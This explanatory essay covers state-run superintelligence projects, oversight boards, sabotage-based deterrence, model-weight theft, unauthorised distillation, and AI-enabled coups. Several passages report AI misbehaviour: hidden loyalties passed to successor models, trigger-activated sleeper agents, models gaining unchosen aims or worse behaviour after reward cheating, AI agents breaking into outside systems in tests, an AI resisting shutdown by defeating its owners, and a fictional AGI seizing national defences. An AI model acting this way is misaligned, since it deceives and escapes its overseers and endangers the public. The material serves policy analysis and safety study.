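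Most of these models end when the first state succeeds, but the loser might keep building. If two states each developed superintelligence with an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%. The winner could try to stop the loser from finishing, but the loser might then decide to fight while it still could.

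## What would a government or military project look like, and who could oversee it?

A government could take control of AI research gradually, from buying companies' services to bringing their most advanced work into a single project under its command. A single project would be easier to guard and to stop. It would probably also be secret, which would silence most of the people who warn of danger today. Oversight would then depend on officials inside the project, a few members of Congress and the spies of rival states.

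### From contracts to a single project

| Form of involvement | What the state does | Who runs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Asks companies to promise tests, audits or better security | Companies |
| Reporting and security rules | Requires companies to disclose what they are training and to guard it | Companies |
| Contracts and subsidies | Pays for work it wants and helps companies get supplies | Companies |
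| Compulsion | Orders companies to accept contracts and decides who gets chips | Companies, under state direction |
| Single national project | Brings the research into one organisation | The state |

A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order didn't specify which tests to run, and the government dropped it in January 2025.

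On paper, the government could compel companies to cooperate without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control the distribution of essential supplies. By directing enough AI chips to its own project, the government could in effect ban large training runs everywhere else without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that this might not work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

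Security is a likely route to a government project. RAND found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights without government help. If a company accepts government guards, background checks on its staff and limits on what they may publish, its staff will work under many of the conditions of a national project, even though the company has not joined one.

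A state can also steer several companies without commanding any of them. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges that Chinese developers give away their model weights as part of a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. One annex covers the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyberspace force. The chairmen behind the report want tougher American policy, and outsiders cannot check its classified annex. Even if every allegation is right, the report describes state support for competing companies, which falls short of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

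### What became of the American proposal

The best-known call for a national project is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. All 12 members approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress set up and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense.

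The proposal was more modest than its name. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which puts an order ahead of almost all others. The research would stay with the companies. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, for Reuters, that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, the administration and Congress both favoured a light touch.

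Since then, US officials have taken up the comparison more than the programme itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026), and the White House has linked its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the same precedent. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not a modern Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze objects that the comparison gives people a cleaned-up picture of their situation. A state programme produced the bomb, whereas today's AI came from the private sector and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

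In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The director of national intelligence leads it with three other officials, including the Pentagon's technology chief. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members. However, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force had no budget and no authority in law. It could not order a company to do anything, including build a superintelligence. Days earlier, companies had signed the White House Accord, a single page with no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined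 to sign.

Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners Axios interviewed, are now chair and vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The technology chapters of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) examine how China gathers data and tries to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights. So the rivalry behind the proposal has not weakened, but as of early December 2026 the United States had no publicly known project to build AGI under government command.

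### Seven things that would have to go right

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out seven challenges that a government project would face. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, and eventually to halt it.

The project would have to stay ahead of other countries and know how large its lead was. It would have to keep its most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and avoid a war, which a large lead might provoke. It would also have to succeed technically, despite possible limits on hardware and algorithms that more funding could not remove, and keep its AI under control.

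Even if all of that went well, the government would still need to turn a clever system into an advantage that no rival could counter. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should plan to do so without using violence, provoking retaliation or taking away its adversaries' sovereignty, but accepts that this may be impossible. The people in charge would also have to refrain from using the system to seize power at home.

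If each of the seven requirements had an independent 90% chance of being met, the project would meet all of them only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The requirements are not really independent, because good security both protects the lead and keeps terrorists out, while hurrying to preserve the lead makes loss of control more likely. Losing control of the AI would also be much worse than wasting money on a project that hits a technical limit, because there may be no second attempt.

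Barnett and Scher rate the national project against three alternatives. "Lock-in" here means a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

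The ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and they rate it best. Their comparison between the national project and light regulation is more interesting, because they favour neither. They judge that centralisation reduces the risk of misuse but makes war and lock-in more likely, and that the risk of losing control is high under both.

That last judgement may be too harsh. Merging the American companies would end the race among them, so the researchers could use the country's whole lead over China to proceed more cautiously. They could also share what they learned about safety, and a single order would be enough to stop the work. But the government might not use the time for caution, and the Commission's phrase "racing to" doesn't suggest that it would.

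### What secrecy takes away

In September 2026, the companies were still working more or less in the open. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk to human survival, and the resignation went viral. Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and Florida went to court to stop it from developing new ones without independent safeguards.

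A researcher who resigned from a classified project could be prosecuted for explaining why, and the state of Florida might not know there was anything to sue over. There would also be no customers to provide evidence. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Harry Truman led the Senate's inquiry into waste in war production, but he dropped his questions about one of the project's sites at the war secretary's request and learned what it was for only after he became president.

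Hastings-Woodhouse tries to rebuild some of these checks inside the project. Technical staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. At the time, OpenAI's rules called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a halt, so that leaders learn of a danger while they still have time to consider it.

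The reports would go to a board, internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. At each checkpoint, the monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It would be separate from the people who manage the risks, which is sensible because engineers who have spent a year on a safeguard are not the best judges of whether it works. The auditors would examine whether the project was managing its risks properly.

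Urgent warnings would need a faster channel, modeled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Project staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel, which would have to resolve their complaint as well as record it. Someone else would speak for them to protect their identity.

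Under the strongest proposal, Congress would give the board, made up of technical experts, legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, work could continue only with a safety case for the next stage. The board would also limit how much of the research AI could take over, with closer supervision as the research sped up.

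On paper, this goes further than anything the companies have accepted, because the board's decisions would bind the project by law. But the board would share leadership of the project with officials from the executive branch. A president determined to beat China could press for board members who agreed, and few people would notice if the work was secret. Two further proposals make it easier for the board to stop the project, which would otherwise look like giving up: a division that tracks foreign projects and prepares for high-stakes diplomacy, and a team that develops ways to check compliance with an international agreement.

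Congress is the most obvious check outside the executive branch. Its members can read classified material, so secrecy does not shut it out completely. The Commission also gets classified briefings and can put what it learns in a secret annex. The larger problems are a lack of expertise and will. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, with independent reviewers placed inside companies immediately. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

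A national project would need oversight every week. A commission could design that oversight, but it would dissolve after delivering its findings. The joint select committee proposed in the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* looks better suited to the ongoing work, provided its members had the clearances and technical staff to understand the project.

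### Would an AI built for defence be more dangerous?

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a superintelligence created in a defence environment would improve itself faster and have a distorted value system. They start from convergent goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, which are usually useful to an AI whatever its ultimate goal. To these they add militarisation, meaning the acquisition of the means to kill an opponent, or change its will, without negotiating.

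An AI might have the goal of making as many people as possible happy. Its owners might still switch it off, a state might attack it, and another research team might build an AI with different aims. If its goal covers the whole Earth, it has a reason to defeat all of them first, however kind the goal is. It would then have the same reasons to acquire weapons as a defence ministry.

The argument applies only to an AI whose goal has no limits. A system that has to defend one airbase until a set date gains nothing by conquering the world. The argument is also strongest if several AIs reach similar power at about the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times during a year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours, though they grant that most existing teams work on narrow AI. If only two national projects succeeded at random times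 during a year, the average gap would be four months, so centralisation might make this kind of war less likely.

They argue that a military project would lead to a faster takeoff because it has people on its side in the early stages. That would be a real advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computers, but it is a doubtful one over a company, which also has willing staff. Companies also already build nearly all the leading models. A government could catch up by taking them over, but the speed would then come from the companies' head start, not from the project's military purpose.

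The claim about values is more plausible, but the history they cite is weak support for it. Christianity and communism both promised people better lives and both produced armed empires, which is a reason to worry about the managers of a military project but is little evidence of how training shapes a machine. Experiments offer better support. In those with OpenAI's o3, training produced an aim that nobody had chosen, and in others, rewarding a model for cheating made it behave worse elsewhere. A system rewarded for deceiving and disabling opponents could come to treat its own operators the same way. Armed forces have a strong interest in preventing this, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to them, but that doesn't mean they know how to train a system to obey.

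Commanders could also lose control by delegating too much, even if the system's values were not distorted. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, opens with an imagined 2030 in which an American AGI insists that only it can stop a Chinese one from destroying the free world. The American system takes over the country's defences, and within 12 hours the Chinese system responds with an all-out attack. The scenario is fictional and proves nothing, but its first step is believable because a government that thinks its enemy's system is faster than any general will be tempted to take human commanders out of its own military decisions.

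### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful mainly as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. People have at least considered remedies for the nuclear case. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to launch first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

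A nuclear strike, however, can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, when people use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release. A national project would avoid that problem by keeping the model secret, but it would concentrate power further, because the person with sole authority over nuclear weapons might also gain authority over a superintelligence. Nuclear history is therefore a better argument for Hastings-Woodhouse's board than for the Commission's race.

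The comparison also fails on risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues took from surveys of AI researchers is 50,000 times Compton's limit. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of a superintelligence from known laws, as the physicists could for the bomb.

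A government could not keep a new Manhattan Project secret either. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a compound in the American desert, visible to any satellite and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. They expect China to attack such a project, or at least sabotage it, before it could finish.

### Rivals as an outside check

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on that expectation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A state that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and gain overwhelming power over its rivals. Other states have a reason to stop the attempt in both cases, and a state that knows this has a reason not to try.

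Their example of an escalation ladder begins with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The steps after that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally a wider conflict.

They argue that this is already the default, because sabotage is much easier than defence. One unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program would be enough to spy on most companies. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

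For deterrence to hold, several conditions have to be met at once:

- Each state can see what the others are building.
- Each can disable a rival's project, and nobody tries to make a project invulnerable. The superpowers accepted something similar in 1972, when a treaty limited their missile defences.
- Everyone knows that the others are ready to act, and what they would do at each step.
- States can tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs an ordinary chatbot.
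- Terrorists and reckless regimes cannot get large numbers of AI chips.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the first two would last. Training a leading model now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and easy to damage, but better algorithms could change that. Security would also have to strike an unlikely balance, strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states in. Sabotage might also escalate, so they rate the risk of war as high here as for a national project.

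Hendrycks and colleagues propose answers to most of these problems. They argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. An AI could carry out the inspection and report only whether a site was creating a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets. This might still work when AI development needs fewer computers. To limit escalation, states could agree on the steps of escalation in advance, prepare cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and build data centres far from cities.

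The answer about inspections is reasonable, but it makes the strategy less appealing, since part of the appeal was avoiding long treaty negotiations. Covert sabotage has a further problem, which is that an attack that looks like an accident does not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage because training runs often fail on their own, which gives an attacker cover. But because such failures are common, a government might also blame a rival for an ordinary bug and retaliate.

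A rough calculation suggests how far states would escalate. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 10% chance of leading to China's ruin, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this. Sabotage then lowers the chance of ruin by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if ruin would be at least 20 times as bad as the likely American response. A deniable hack easily meets that condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country may well not, unless China's leaders come to see ruin as much more likely. MAIM is therefore more believable as a way to slow projects down than as a guarantee that nobody will finish one.

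Gradual progress creates another problem because it gives a rival no clear moment to strike. If ten companies each release a slightly better model every few months, no single release looks like a bid for dominance. A national project at a secured site would be a much clearer target.

A foreign government is also a poor substitute for an overseer. It would have as much reason to wreck a safe American superintelligence as a dangerous one, and perhaps more, because the safe one would obey its owners. The threat of sabotage would also weaken oversight at home, because a project that expected spies and saboteurs would restrict what its staff could say, share less with Congress and treat dissenters as security risks.

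## How could someone take control of a system they did not build?

Spies with enough access to sabotage a rival's AI project could often steal the model weights, or the research secrets behind them, instead. A competitor without this access can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. People who already work for the project, or command it, can seize the system without having to copy or move it.

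| What the taker gets | What they gain | What they still lack | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy to run and alter in private | Compute, staff who know the model, later versions | The copy never expires, but newer models overtake it |
| Research secrets | Better methods for building their own models | A finished model and the compute to train one | Until competitors find or publish the same methods |
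| Abilities, copied from answers | A quicker and cheaper way to improve their own model | The original weights, its safeguards, any unreleased model | The abilities stay, but keeping up takes new answers from each new model |
| Command of the system | The newest version and the computers it runs on | The consent of staff, the public and other institutions | Until someone is able to stop them |

Downloading openly released weights gives a person much the same thing as stealing them. It isn't exploitation, because the developer agreed to it.

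### Stolen weights

Someone who copies the weights of a finished model avoids the cost of training it. They can run it where the developer can't monitor it and train it further, for example so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons. But they do not get the developer's data centres. A thief with a hundredth of the developer's compute could run 10,000 copies where the developer runs a million, which would be plenty for a wave of cyberattacks but not for keeping up with the developer in research.

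The thief also gets only the version they copied. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate, a thief who only ran the copy would be behind by a factor of ten after one year and a hundred after two. But a stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief build its successor. Theft therefore becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of the research, and the scenario "AI 2027" includes a theft at about the time this happens.

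The first systematic account of how to prevent such a theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive was one of the authors. They also defined five security levels by the attackers that each level should usually stop:

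| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Attackers in this scheme range in strength from one person with a few days and $1,000 to an operation of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion.

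The leading companies do not appear to have reached the top of this scale. Anthropic has used its own ASL-3 standard for its more capable models since May 2025. AI Lab Watch, a site that examines AI companies' safety plans, noted that the standard promises strong protection against most attackers but excludes states that single out the company. The site also found that Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with roughly SL4 for when people have almost no part in AI research. In the site's view, DeepMind gave neither the details to make the plan credible nor a way to hold the company to it.

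According to the online essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was once the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states. It has since become more modest. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and said the strictest safeguards might be out of reach unless companies and governments acted together. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Work on SL5 is at an early stage, and the first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. A state that made a leading company's weights a top priority could therefore probably get them.

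AI may also make the lower levels less safe than they look. RAND ranked attackers by their people, money and expertise, and AI makes up for a shortage of all of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on how criminals and spies had used its models, described individuals attacking many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. A security level that stops a small gang today might not stop the same gang next year. Anthropic's safety policy has no separate category for offensive hacking, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, found that hacking was the biggest single reason for changes in the assessment, including changes to the appendix on protecting weights.

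In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models' answers, not of stealing model weights. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Research secrets

A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded machines, but its researchers have to know its methods to do their jobs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the earlier framework to the harder problem of protecting these methods. They are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and someone can give a few of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND counted 44 ways to attack them and again proposed five levels of security.

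Someone who steals methods still needs chips, data and skilled people to build a working model, but the methods improve every model the thief trains afterwards. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory that learned a year's worth of a leader's secrets could get as much from 100,000 chips as it used to get from 300,000. The advantage ends when competitors work out the same methods, which may not take long while several companies are working on the same problems.

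In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The law can punish an engineer who copies files, but it is much harder to stop one who changes employers and remembers what worked. A government that tried would also prevent a lot of ordinary hiring.

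### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The technique is standard and legitimate, and companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

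In September, Anthropic published larger figures:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

It also accused SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving totals. Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times the size of the three campaigns that Anthropic had reported in February. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that an earlier letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers gave a lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added.

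A company that copies another company's model can reveal sensitive information to it. Anthropic found that, in ten days, Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as its own model's. One of those customers, probably connected to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a person and so unknowingly sent it to an American company.

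US agencies made similar accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They added that the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training one of DeepSeek's models leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation. On the government's role, they wrote only that the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the government was aware of the campaigns but did not direct them, they are exploitation by companies, not part of the military route.

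A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian calls distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Fortune (2026) also described a dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins, and noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

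Using fake identities and stolen payment cards is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Tian is right that the technique itself is common, though, and it is fair to ask why a company that trained its models on other people's books should own everything that can be learned from its models' answers. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the accused companies did not reply to requests for comment on the advisory. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion. It has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it says these cases strengthen the argument for limits because copying on this scale also requires advanced chips.

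It's less clear how much these companies gain from copying. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than they collected. A copied model could also become better at dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the answers contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Blocking would probably slow a copier's progress, but a company that lost access would keep its current model and have to make further improvements itself.

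Blocking unauthorised distillation will be difficult. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls do not cover it. Uren thinks most government measures would have little effect, because a grey market already sells access to American models in China. Students, professors and programmers pay for this access, and AI companies can buy the resulting records of their conversations. Uren sees more promise in punishing particular companies, but to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, the US government reportedly shelved a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek.

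The agencies also advised companies to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get bad answers and have no way of finding out.

### Weights that anyone may download

A developer who publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of it. Other people can then study it or train it for something else, and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Chinese companies in particular have taken up this practice, and researchers told CBS News that it is helping to close the gap between China and the United States.

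Open release has strong defenders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report on an open letter that summer about the importance of open-weight models. Open release can also help oversight, because outside researchers can examine a model without the company's permission. This outside scrutiny is needed more than it should be, because developers' own testing often falls short. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four practices suited to models that can't be recalled after release. Developers had followed all four for one family and none for most.

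People can also lawfully download a model that was built by illicit copying. If a company distils Claude through fake accounts and then publishes its own model's weights, a hospital or a criminal on another continent can download those weights and gain Claude's abilities without breaking any rule, even though Claude's developer never agreed to this. Stricter laws against theft would not apply to these downloaders because they have taken nothing, and a ban on open weights would also affect developers who had copied nobody.

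### Seizure from within

Criminals can gain temporary control of a model. In one case Anthropic described, attackers used a customer's stolen access to Claude for about three weeks to target other organisations. Anthropic could cut those attackers off, but a chief executive, general or president who turned an AI project to their own ends would control who had access.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how someone who has taken control of an AI system might then take over a country. It starts from a traditional check on usurpers, which is that even dictators need other people to stay in power. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse or warn someone.

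Even a small chance that each participant will refuse and report a plot makes a large plot likely to be exposed. If a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI that never refuses replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. Real people's decisions are not independent, because one refusal can encourage others and one arrest can silence them. Copies of a single AI model are even less independent, so if one copy is willing to carry out an illegal order, the rest probably are too.

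In the simplest version, leaders openly replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A head of state might insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little.

A subtler danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the owner or the law. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, especially once AI does most of the research. Such a person could tell the AI systems doing that research to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and no human except the instigator would need to know. Years later, the army might buy robots that behaved perfectly in every test and then took part in a coup. Researchers have already trained experimental models, known as sleeper agents, that behave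 well until a particular signal appears.

A small group could also keep the best system to itself and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Companies already hold models back for good reasons, such as caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no current plans to release a model stronger than those it sold, and that it was less confident than before in its assessment of the risks. Withholding a model for such reasons still leaves people inside the company with an ability that nobody outside has.

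Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies write rules against using AI for a coup and enforce them, including against their own leaders. Companies should also have their models audited for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Governments should set out in advance what they may use advanced AI for, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots and one company's model was disloyal, its robots would be outnumbered two to one.

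Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about handing their weapons over to software, but think competition with a rival could hurry them. A coup would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed out.

Anyone attempting this is also unlikely to have the best AI to themselves. The leading companies' systems are currently close in capability, so a plotter at one company would face comparable systems at the others. This is probably the best reason not to expect such a coup soon, though it would no longer hold if recursive improvement put one company far ahead or a government merged all the companies into a single project.

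The AI might also fail to do what the plotter wanted. OpenAI's o3 developed an aim in training that nobody had chosen, and a planted loyalty might go wrong in the same way. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their systems and could not easily use other people to control them. This might deter a sensible plotter, but a reckless one would put everyone at risk of losing control to the AI as well as to the plotter.

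The proposed rules would be hard to apply if a disputed election left two people each claiming to be the lawful president. An AI trained never to help with a coup would have to decide which of them was staging one. If it refused them both, the country might have no working army.

### Who watches the people inside?

Tighter security makes a seizure from within harder to catch, because fewer people can see what goes into a model's training and notice that someone is making it loyal to themselves. Guards and security staff are little help, because they normally answer to the leaders who would be giving the orders. Publishing the weights makes a seizure easier to catch, since thousands of researchers could look for a hidden loyalty, but it also gives the model to anyone who would otherwise have had to steal it.

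Selling access through an interface is a compromise that leaves some of both problems. Outsiders can test how the model behaves but not how the company trained it, and they can distil it by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. The exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues also protected these models from copying.

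Some precautions work against both thieves and usurpers. A company can require several people to approve any copying of the weights or any change to a model's training, which stops a lone spy and slows down a chief executive. It can also keep records that nobody can alter. Anthropic plans to collect the records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This would be more convincing if someone outside the company held a copy, since a leader who controls the archive can also shut it down. It would also help if another developer's model did some of the searching, because Anthropic's own model might have the same loyalties it was meant to detect.

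Auditors do not need the weights either, because they can question a model and read about its training without being able to copy it. Research secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who learns exactly how a company trained a model also learns how to train one. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting over half of METR's most informative evidence, and it would have the same reason to redact evidence about a secret loyalty.

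Sharing the weights of the strongest systems makes theft more likely. If five institutions each held a copy, and each had an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 23%. Congress, the courts and rival companies could instead use the model through an interface while the weights stayed in one place, but whoever ran that place could cut off their access at the start of a coup.

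## Could rivals build superintelligence together?

Close allies could probably build superintelligence together, since they have shared expensive and sensitive technology before. A joint project between the United States and China is much less likely, although it would do the most to end the race between them. The most detailed proposal therefore starts with a group of allies and is meant to give everyone else a reason not to compete. Starting with allies makes agreement easier, but countries outside the group may see it as one more rival.

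### Bostrom's case for starting early

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that the outcome could depend heavily on how much AI developers work together. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, lists the benefits he expected from collaboration. Developers who aren't racing a rival can take more precautions and spend longer on hard decisions. They can also share what they learn about safety. States have less reason to fight over the result, and more people benefit from it.

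Bostrom thought states might agree to share more easily than one would expect, because each extra unit of wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. If superintelligence would make its owner a thousand times richer, a state that settled for a tenth of that would still be a hundred times richer, and might not think the rest worth a war. The rest might seem more valuable, though, if money could buy extra years of life. Sharing also has less appeal for a state that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival, because it gains nothing when both get richer.

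Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knows who would win. A state that might lose has a reason to favour rules that treat losers well, but that reason disappears once the state is clearly ahead. However, few people take the subject seriously so early. He therefore suggested beginning with a statement of intent, the common good principle, under which developers would create superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow moral ideals that most people accept. Developers give up almost nothing by signing it, so it is easy to adopt but also easy to abandon. One member of the reading group predicted that everyone would support it until somebody got ahead.

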